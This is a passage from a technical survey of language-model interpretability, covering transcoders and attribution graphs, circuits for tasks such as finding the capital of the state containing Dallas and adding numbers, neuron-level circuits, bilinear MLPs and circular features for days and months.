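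They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Replacing all the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder produces what they call a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for detailed study they make a version specific to one prompt.

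Researchers run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and how much each normalisation step rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the output predicted from the features. If the real output along some direction is 5 and the features supply 4.2, the error term supplies the other 0.8. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the result can then match the original model's activations on that prompt exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

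With attention and rescaling fixed, the only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The number on each connection is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight between the two, and the numbers going into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

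Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all possible paths and remove the least influential nodes. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. A graph's completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the remaining nodes account for. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70. Finally, the researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand.

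### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first inferring that the state is Texas, or by using a learned association between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents an attribution graph for this prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

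They tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento". Unlike the learned maps that Sutter and colleagues criticised, these features were not trained to make swaps succeed, and the researchers had labelled and grouped them before measuring any effects. The swap is therefore much less likely to have joined two unrelated directions. Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed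 much stronger activation, which may mean that those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

The activations at "Dallas" and the rest of the prompt together determine the answer, so one could also say that these activations already encode "Austin" non-linearly. But that description gives no reason to expect that replacing Texas with California will produce Sacramento.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the explanation primarily describes the substitute model. It holds for Claude only if the substitute is faithful, and matching outputs can't establish that. The objection is right about the graph, but the interventions partly answer it, because they change the original model and the researchers observe that model's own output. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a model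 that also processes images. But they ran their interventions on the version with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so those experiments test the replacement and tell us less about the original.

Even results from interventions on the original model need careful interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects before that layer appear automatically. They consider changes in the model's final output the best evidence. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

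### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Addition allows a more thorough check, because researchers can run the model on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature is active. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum ends in 5". In another, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate "the sum is near 92". Together, these results give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

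They call the middle features on these paths lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. A step of this kind has to exist for the same reason that one neuron can't compute XOR. Suppose a single feature that reads the two numbers directly were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input is a weighted sum with a separate term for each number, so

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

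If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the separate numbers and a general feature for their sum. The same argument applies to neurons, so this step is unlikely to be an artefact of replacing them with transcoder features.

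The intervention results mostly matched the graph. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the approximate-size path largely intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91.

Better evidence comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in academic citations. In one, the journal *Polymer* had volume number 36, and the year before its first volume was 1959. Their sum is 1995, the year the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A feature found in plain sums behaved as expected in a very different setting, which is the kind of success Geiger and colleagues ask of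 a good explanation.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph. Human labels weren't always reliable either. Ameisen and colleagues first relied on ordinary text examples and thought the "6 plus 9" feature simply meant "the sum ends in 5". They discovered the mistake only from the plots over all 10,000 sums, and no such complete check exists for most features in ordinary language.

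### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Since 2025, researchers have used these graphs to compare models and to study internal steps that don't appear in the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked whether models prepare for a word before they produce it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

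In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to produce "an" in cases they had gotten right. In cases they had gotten wrong, multiplying the features' strength by five made "an" much more likely, but boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common.

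Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the score of the word "an" directly, by pointing partly in its direction, rather than through intermediate features. They changed the "accountant" features while freezing all the others. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the effect therefore passes through the intermediate features, which is direct evidence that the computation takes more than one step.

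The models showed less planning in poetry. Larger Qwen-3 models often selected a rhyme early but rarely used it to choose the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had found this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote a line ending in that word, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

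A graph can also explain why a linear probe works. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced contributions back from a probe's reading instead of from the next word. They tested a probe that detects toxic text in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. When they removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, its average reading fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the predicted word never changed. Removing the features that appeared only in the next word's graph changed the word every time and barely moved the reading. The separation was less clean for a probe that detects true statements, and in a Llama model, removing the features found only in that probe's graph hardly affected its reading. Where the method works, it could show which earlier features produce the XORs that probes can read for no obvious reason.

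### What the graphs leave out

The error terms in a graph have no inputs and no interpretation. In the largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token. For the 18-layer model it was about 11.5%, with 88 active features. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asked for malicious code in deliberately garbled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

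Such errors are more serious on some prompts than on others. Without corrections, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was hard because it used varied text and left out tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest Qwen-3 model on prompts from one task. Such a score may be enough for studying that task, but it doesn't show that the replacement is accurate in general. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes.

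Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should continue with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention went to that word. In multiple-choice questions, the graph can show that the model copied the letter of the correct option but omit the step where it recognised which option was correct. The usual interventions don't reveal this either, because they also hold attention fixed.

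Features can partly explain where an attention head attends, because the score that decides how much one token attends to another is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. Ge and colleagues used this to study GPT-2 small on a text that contained "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", an attention head attended to the first "M", which let the model predict "M" again. The largest contributions to the attention score came from pairing a feature for "Web" at the current token with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues consider this approach natural but warn that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Several heads may also contribute to the same behavior, in which case explaining them one at a time could be misleading.

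### Weights for every prompt, graphs for one

Transcoders were attractive mainly because the weight between two features doesn't depend on the input. But an attribution graph describes only one prompt, which raises the question of why researchers don't read the weights instead.

Most of the large weights between features in a big transcoder are irrelevant. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some weight between them. Many of these pairs are never active together in real text, so the weight never has any effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

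Accounting for how often features are active together removed much of the clutter. However, this correction changed the ranking substantially, even promoting some connections with tiny weights, and it handles suppression badly. If one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are rarely active together, so the method treats an important connection as irrelevant. Restricting the analysis to addition worked better. Among features active on sums, most connections made sense, and together they formed a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59.

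Features can also be too specific for a general circuit. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that each covered some of the contexts. Larger transcoders tended to have more specialised features.

A graph for one prompt also normally contains only the features that were active, so it misses others that an intervention can activate. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often the set of active features changes in graphs between SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer. The features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the resulting change.

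Li's remedy is to predict every feature's new score, including those of inactive features, and then select the strongest again. In one pair of layers, this cut the typical error in the predicted feature strengths from 74% to 12% of the true change. But these predictions gave worse estimates of the effect on the model's choice of verb form than the standard graph's did. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change in the activations than the model made. In an SAE that keeps every positive feature, features crossing zero contributed only 5% of the change. Li studied only SAEs, so transcoder graphs may be affected to a different degree.

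### The right output by the wrong steps

A transcoder can predict a layer's output very well and still compute it differently from the layer. Olah, who had argued for transcoder-like decompositions, now considers this the most worrying problem with them. A transcoder is meant to describe how the layer computes its output, and that description can be wrong. Poorly chosen features in an SAE make its description awkward but not false, because an SAE only describes the contents of a vector.

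Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that replaces each value in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per value, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), sum to exactly this, and a transcoder trained on varied data learns the same solution. When Olah repeated one input many times in the training data, with its first three values equal to 1 and the rest 0, the transcoder learned a feature specific to that input, although the layer applies the same computation to every input.

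A simplified version with three non-negative inputs shows why training favours this and what goes wrong. The special feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds its strength to all three outputs. Each ordinary feature subtracts half of each of the other two inputs from its own, as in ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), so it stays inactive on the repeated input.

| Input | Correct output | Active features | Transcoder's output |
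|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | one ordinary | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1), repeated | (1, 1, 1) | the special one | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0), rare | (1, 1, 0) | two ordinary | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

On the repeated input, the special feature activates in place of three others, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The transcoder makes no error on the common inputs but a large error on a rare one. Someone reading its features would also conclude that the layer had memorised a particular input.

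Olah's proposed remedy compares how the real layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. Raising the first input affects only the first output of the real layer, but near the repeated input it would raise all three outputs of the transcoder in the table. Adding a penalty for such differences to the training loss removed the special feature in Olah's experiment, though it left some ordinary features slightly distorted. Olah describes the result as very preliminary. In a model with superposition, the real layer's responses also include small side effects of neurons taking part in several computations at once, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

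Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong because their features can skip steps. Suppose one layer of the XOR circuit computes AND and the next computes ReLU(a + b − 2·AND). A cross-layer transcoder could use three features in the first layer. ReLU(a + b − 1) writes AND to that layer's output, while ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) write XOR straight to the next layer's output. This is exact on all four ordinary inputs and never needs more than one active feature. The same is true of a transcoder that copies the real steps, so the training loss may not favor the real ones. But with these three features, the resulting graph has no connection from AND to XOR, so it would wrongly suggest that silencing the AND neuron leaves XOR intact.

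Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph was shorter and easier to read, but it left out this reinforcement, which may be part of the original model's computation.

They also measured how well the prompt-specific replacement predicts the effects of changes to the original model. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore a good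 source of hypotheses about which features matter, but the later steps of a long chain still need to be tested directly.

### Features that match a neuron, and features that don't

If transcoders recover the real steps of a layer, those trained from different random starting points should find largely the same features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that this holds mainly for features that closely match a single neuron in both their input and output directions. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, roughly 8,100 were of this kind. In a second training run, 94% of those reappeared, compared with about 9% of the rest.

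The features that match neurons are a minority of the dictionary but are often active. Across 13 openly available transcoders, they made up around half of the active features in late layers, and 83% in late layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They were much rarer in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes, as Olah had suggested. The agreement came mostly from the features that match neurons.

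Shabalin and Piotrowski also question reconstruction error as a measure of quality. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders beat a small set of strongly active neurons at reconstructing a layer's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this when the neurons' output was left unadjusted. They then trained a single linear map to adjust the neurons' combined output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the next-word probabilities better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without making the replacement behave more like the original.

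Many of the other features respond to specific things that no single neuron picks out, such as a particular pair of words. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 such pairs, the example that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair 76% of the time. For neurons, this almost never happened. These features can usefully label what is in the text, but a feature that changes from one training run to the next and doesn't respond as the layer does is weak evidence for a step in the model's own computation. In late layers, the most dependable parts of a transcoder circuit are largely the model's own neurons.

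## Circuits built from neurons themselves in language models

If the most dependable parts of a transcoder circuit are often neurons, researchers might be able to skip the transcoder and trace the neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the prevailing assumption that this wouldn't work because neurons are polysemantic and a circuit made of them would be too large to read. They concluded that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

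### Where to measure a neuron

Earlier comparisons with SAE features usually treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as neurons, but each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, 14,336 neurons feed into 4,096 entries. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the layer multiplies them by W_out. The non-linear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the model's features to align with individual neurons. Nothing comparable encourages features to align with the output entries.

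They compared the two choices on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should score "are" above "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars", it should score "have" above "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select the most important units and 40 other pairs to test the resulting circuit. In the test, they replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how far the model still scored the right verb above the wrong one.

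Suppose this gap is 5 in the full model and 1 when every unit is set to its average value. A circuit that preserves a gap of 4.6 has a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The reverse test sets the circuit's units to their average values and leaves the rest of the model intact. If a gap of 1.2 remains, the score is 0.05, and a score near 0 means the circuit has left out little that matters. By these measures, circuits made of neuron activations could be about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries, though they were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

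### Estimating which neurons matter

The rest of the gap came from the method of selecting neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so researchers usually estimate their importance from gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between a neuron's activation on one sentence and its activation on the paired sentence. This takes a lot of compute, and other researchers had found it noisy in deep models.

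Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP, which takes a single gradient through a simplified copy of the model. As in an attribution graph, attention and rescaling stay fixed for a given sentence, and so does part of each neuron's non-linearity. Neurons in Llama are *gated*, meaning that each one computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and outputs

g · σ(g) · u

where σ(g) lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as g grows. RelP treats σ(g) as a constant, which leaves the product of g and u. A product needs one more correction. If g = 3, u = 4 and σ(g) is about 1, the output is 12, but multiplying each factor by its gradient credits 12 to g and another 12 to u. RelP therefore halves both.

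With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which closed the gap with SAE features. Arora and colleagues describe the circuit as having on the order of 100 neurons. They count a neuron separately at each token position, but even if all 200 were at one position, they would be fewer than one in 2,000 of the neurons there. The simplified copy serves only to select the neurons, and the final tests use the original model. Neurons also came close to SAE features on two Gemma 2 models.

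The connections are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read one at a time.

Some of the neurons have clear meanings. For example, one responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to label. An automatic description of one important neuron mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"). Arora and colleagues looked at examples themselves and found that its activation is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Both meanings involve the plural, so the neuron is at least relevant to the task.

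### The capital of Texas, in neurons

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of Llama trained to follow instructions answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons after excluding 12 that are active on almost everything. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoder features in Claude.

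The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any of the other groups also altered the top answer as expected, except for the "state" group. On most of the 50 questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

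So the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin don't depend on describing the model with learned features. But the evidence for the individual groups is weaker than the match suggests. Arora and colleagues knew which groups to expect when they chose the 23 neurons, and the diagram leaves out the other 234. Some neurons also fit their group's label poorly. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

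### A small circuit is not always a readable one

The agreement test compares neurons only with SAE features, although transcoders are probably the stronger alternative. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than SAE features trained on the same model and data. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that each MLP layer's output is a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity to these vectors was 52.6% higher for a transcoder's directions than for an SAE's.

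Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared neurons with transcoders. With 10 to 100 active units per token, attribution graphs built from one family of transcoders accounted for more of the model's behaviour than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from another family did not. They also ran an automated test of how distinct each unit's examples are from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A label such as "Texas" may therefore be accurate when a neuron is strongly active but misleading when it is weakly active.

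In one case, a transcoder clarified what the neurons were doing. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active, none of which represents only "red". Transcoder features at the same layer each combine two to four neurons, and some of these features represent "red".

For arithmetic, the two methods mostly find the same parts. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that closely match these neurons, and removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Larger transcoders seem to bring limited benefits. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in a second training run, compared with 20,480 units in the layer itself if each neuron counts twice, once for positive and once for negative activations.

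### Which sport does Michael Jordan play?

These circuits identify neurons and what they respond to, but they don't explain how the weights turn "Dallas" into "Texas". In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) had attempted that kind of explanation for a similar task. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, so the model must compute something like an AND of the two names. The researchers expected heavy superposition, since a model benefits from storing as many facts as it can.

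The Google DeepMind team first worked out where the recall happens. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the tokens of the name together at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this combination into a vector from which a weighted sum can read the sport. An attention head in layer 16 moves the answer to the end of the prompt.

They tested this account by simplifying the model. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear readout derived from that head's weights, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. The starting accuracy was 100% because they had selected athletes the model knew. When they also removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards, and read the answer after layer 6, accuracy was still 85%. These results support a multi-step circuit in which the five MLPs together count as one step.

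Inside that step, they made much less progress. Their simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons compute ANDs directly, in the style of ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), and that each one adds every known fact about that person to the stream. Several experiments contradicted it:

- If the neurons all work in parallel, it shouldn't matter whether the five MLPs can read each other's outputs. But performance dropped significantly when the team replaced the signals between pairs of MLPs with averages.
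- The same neurons should matter for every fact about one person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact had almost no relation to its importance for another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between two facts that were both years.
- Each AND should appear at the neuron's own non-linearity. The team measured this by adding a neuron's responses to "Michael Jordan" and "Keith Smith" and subtracting its responses to "Michael Smith" and "Keith Jordan". The result is 0 for a weighted sum and 1 for a perfect AND. In the median neuron, only about 23% of this quantity arose at the neuron's own non-linearity, so earlier neurons had already computed most of it.

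The computation therefore has intermediate steps, but the team couldn't say what they represent. Their second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each full name into a nearly unique code, and the later ones look that code up. If the early layers only scrambled names, they would show no trace of the sport. But a linear probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, so they must contain some knowledge of particular people. A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly scramble, fits the evidence but is very hard to test.

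The Google DeepMind team did find one meaningful neuron, in layer 5. It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, separating the two groups with an AUC of 0.89. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responds to unrelated text, including "External" in the heading "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues think they failed because the task consists almost entirely of memorisation. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball. A network that follows a general rule needs intermediate quantities, which researchers can look for, while a lookup table needs only the names and the answers. Using one neuron per athlete would be easy to read but wasteful, and training doesn't favour readable arrangements. Small networks trained to memorise random labels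 for pairs of integers were no easier to interpret.

The team acknowledges that it can't rule out having missed a readable structure. The five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and 1,500 facts are too few to determine what each neuron does. RelP, which didn't exist at the time, might identify a smaller set of important neurons for this task, but it wouldn't by itself explain how their weights encode the facts. For practical purposes, the team recommends treating the early MLPs as a large table that assigns a vector to each name, and studying how later layers use that vector.

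### How much non-linearity is there to explain?

If most of what an MLP layer does were close to a weighted sum, the hard cases might be fairly rare. An experiment on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, supports this idea. For each MLP layer, a researcher took two existing SAEs, one for the residual stream before the layer and one for the layer's output. They then predicted the output features from the input features in two ways, with a single linear map and with a small neural network.

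The network was better on average, but mainly because of a few features. The researcher counted an output feature as nearly linear if the linear map's error on it, after scaling, was at most 0.001 higher than the network's:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear features | 78% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99.1% |

The worst exceptions were often features that activated extremely strongly on the first few tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break. These features probably matter little for the meaning of a sentence.

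Further training with a penalty on the weights made some of the connections very simple. One output feature was approximately

0.26 · "former" + 0.23 · "old" + 0.10 · "young"

One output feature behaves like "former or old or young". An OR normally requires a non-linear step, because it should stay at 1 when two of its inputs are present. But a single token can't be both "old" and "young", so a sum works just as well here. Another output feature detects words like "said" when no quotation comes before them. The linear map computes it by subtracting a feature for "said" after a quotation from a general feature for "said". This works because the general feature is active whenever the after-quotation feature is.

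In both examples, logic that looks non-linear reduces to a weighted sum because of which features occur together in real text. An intervention that activates "old" and "young" at once could reveal a non-linearity that doesn't appear in ordinary text. The linear map also doesn't explain the feature for "said" after a quotation, which must have been computed non-linearly earlier.

The percentages may also overstate how linear the layers are. The researcher called the 0.001 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and a rarely active feature adds little to the average error even if the linear map predicts it badly. The SAE's own ReLU has also already acted on the input features.

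The results for names are very different. If an MLP responded linearly to first names and surnames, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would add up to the same vector as its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". In Pythia 2.8B, Google DeepMind found that most of the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 were 60% to 70% of the way from matching this pattern to breaking it completely. An average over all features is therefore weak evidence about the neurons needed for a particular task. It is still a reason to start with the simplest explanation and look for a non-linear step only where a weighted sum fails.

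### Neurons that only multiply

Another option is to change the non-linearity so that researchers can analyse the weights exactly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied gated layers without the σ term. Each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of its input:

h = (W·x) ⊙ (V·x)

output = P·h

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and P plays the role of W_out. When a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that multiplies them computes AND exactly. If both of the neuron's weighted sums are instead a − b, it computes (a − b)², which on the same four inputs equals XOR, a function that a single ReLU neuron can't compute.

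The advantage is that any output of the layer is a sum over *pairs* of inputs, each pair with a fixed weight. For an output direction of interest, these weights form a symmetric matrix Q, and the output is xᵀQx. Standard linear algebra then rewrites this as

λ₁·(v₁·x)² + λ₂·(v₂·x)² + …

where the vectors vᵢ (the eigenvectors of Q) are at right angles to each other and the numbers λᵢ (its eigenvalues) measure their importance. For the AND neuron, this gives

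a·b = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

which is the difference of squares that Lawrence Chan had guessed for the modular addition networks. Here it is exact, and it follows from the weights without running the model on any data.

The method worked well on image classifiers. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Another network learned to recognise images that resembled a particular picture or its negative. A single eigenvector was enough to reveal the picture, because the square is large for a strong match with either the picture or its negative.

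The evidence for language models is more limited. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues examined a feature that activates when a word such as "not" appears and the model would otherwise expect a negative word such as "bad". The feature promotes positive words instead. Its largest weights connect negation features with negative-sentiment features, and neither kind has much effect alone, as expected of an AND. An approximation using two eigenvectors predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear, but they also tested the approximation on many features in three small models. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and with two it exceeded 0.75 for most features.

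These results still depend on SAEs, which supplied the input and output features for the language models. A researcher can read from the weights exactly how the layer combines its inputs, but not which inputs and outputs are meaningful. An individual eigenvector might not have a single meaning, particularly when many of them matter, because the eigenvectors have to be at right angles to each other.

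Bilinear models, which remove σ, reached the same loss as ordinary gated models for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. Existing models don't have bilinear layers, but part of the analysis still applies to them. When a gated neuron is strongly active, σ(g) is close to 1, so the neuron roughly multiplies g by u. Shabalin and Piotrowski use this approximation to find one input direction for a neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones.

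A more drastic change is to force most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this and found small circuits whose neurons often matched natural concepts. Sparser weights made the models less capable, but larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

### Steps without a learned dictionary, and features without steps

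The Texas circuit and the athlete study show that the case for multi-step circuits doesn't depend on the case for linear features. In the Texas circuit, researchers could follow the computation from a city to its state to the state's capital without a learned dictionary of directions, so the result doesn't require that an SAE or a transcoder has found the right features. The circuit is still compatible with linear representation, because the neurons write along fixed directions in the residual stream.

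For the athletes, the linear features were clear in the input and output. The names entered as a sum of vectors, and the sport could be recovered afterwards with a weighted sum. But the researchers found no interpretable steps in between, and they doubted that better features would have helped.

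## Circular and curved features in language models

Some features seem to need more than one direction. For example, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and a list of separate directions doesn't capture that order.

### When a plane counts as one feature

Any two linear features span a plane, so researchers need a reason to call a plane one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a statistical test. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits these numbers into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

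- The two parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be.
- On some of the inputs b is always zero, and the remaining inputs never produce those values. A feature that gives each breed of dog its own axis is like this.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. A full circle is irreducible, since a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible heights, and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Seven exact points on a circle, one for each day of the week, are a harder case. On a strict reading they meet the second condition, because a line through any two days contains two sevenths of the data.

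Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use two graded scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE could describe a circle with two directions, but both would be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It is more likely to learn many similar directions within the circle's plane. The team therefore grouped SAE features by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th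 on a combined score. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months. The team found few other interpretable examples and couldn't tell whether few exist or the method misses them.

### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B, whose activations on these prompts also form circles, got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about as many as it would get by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

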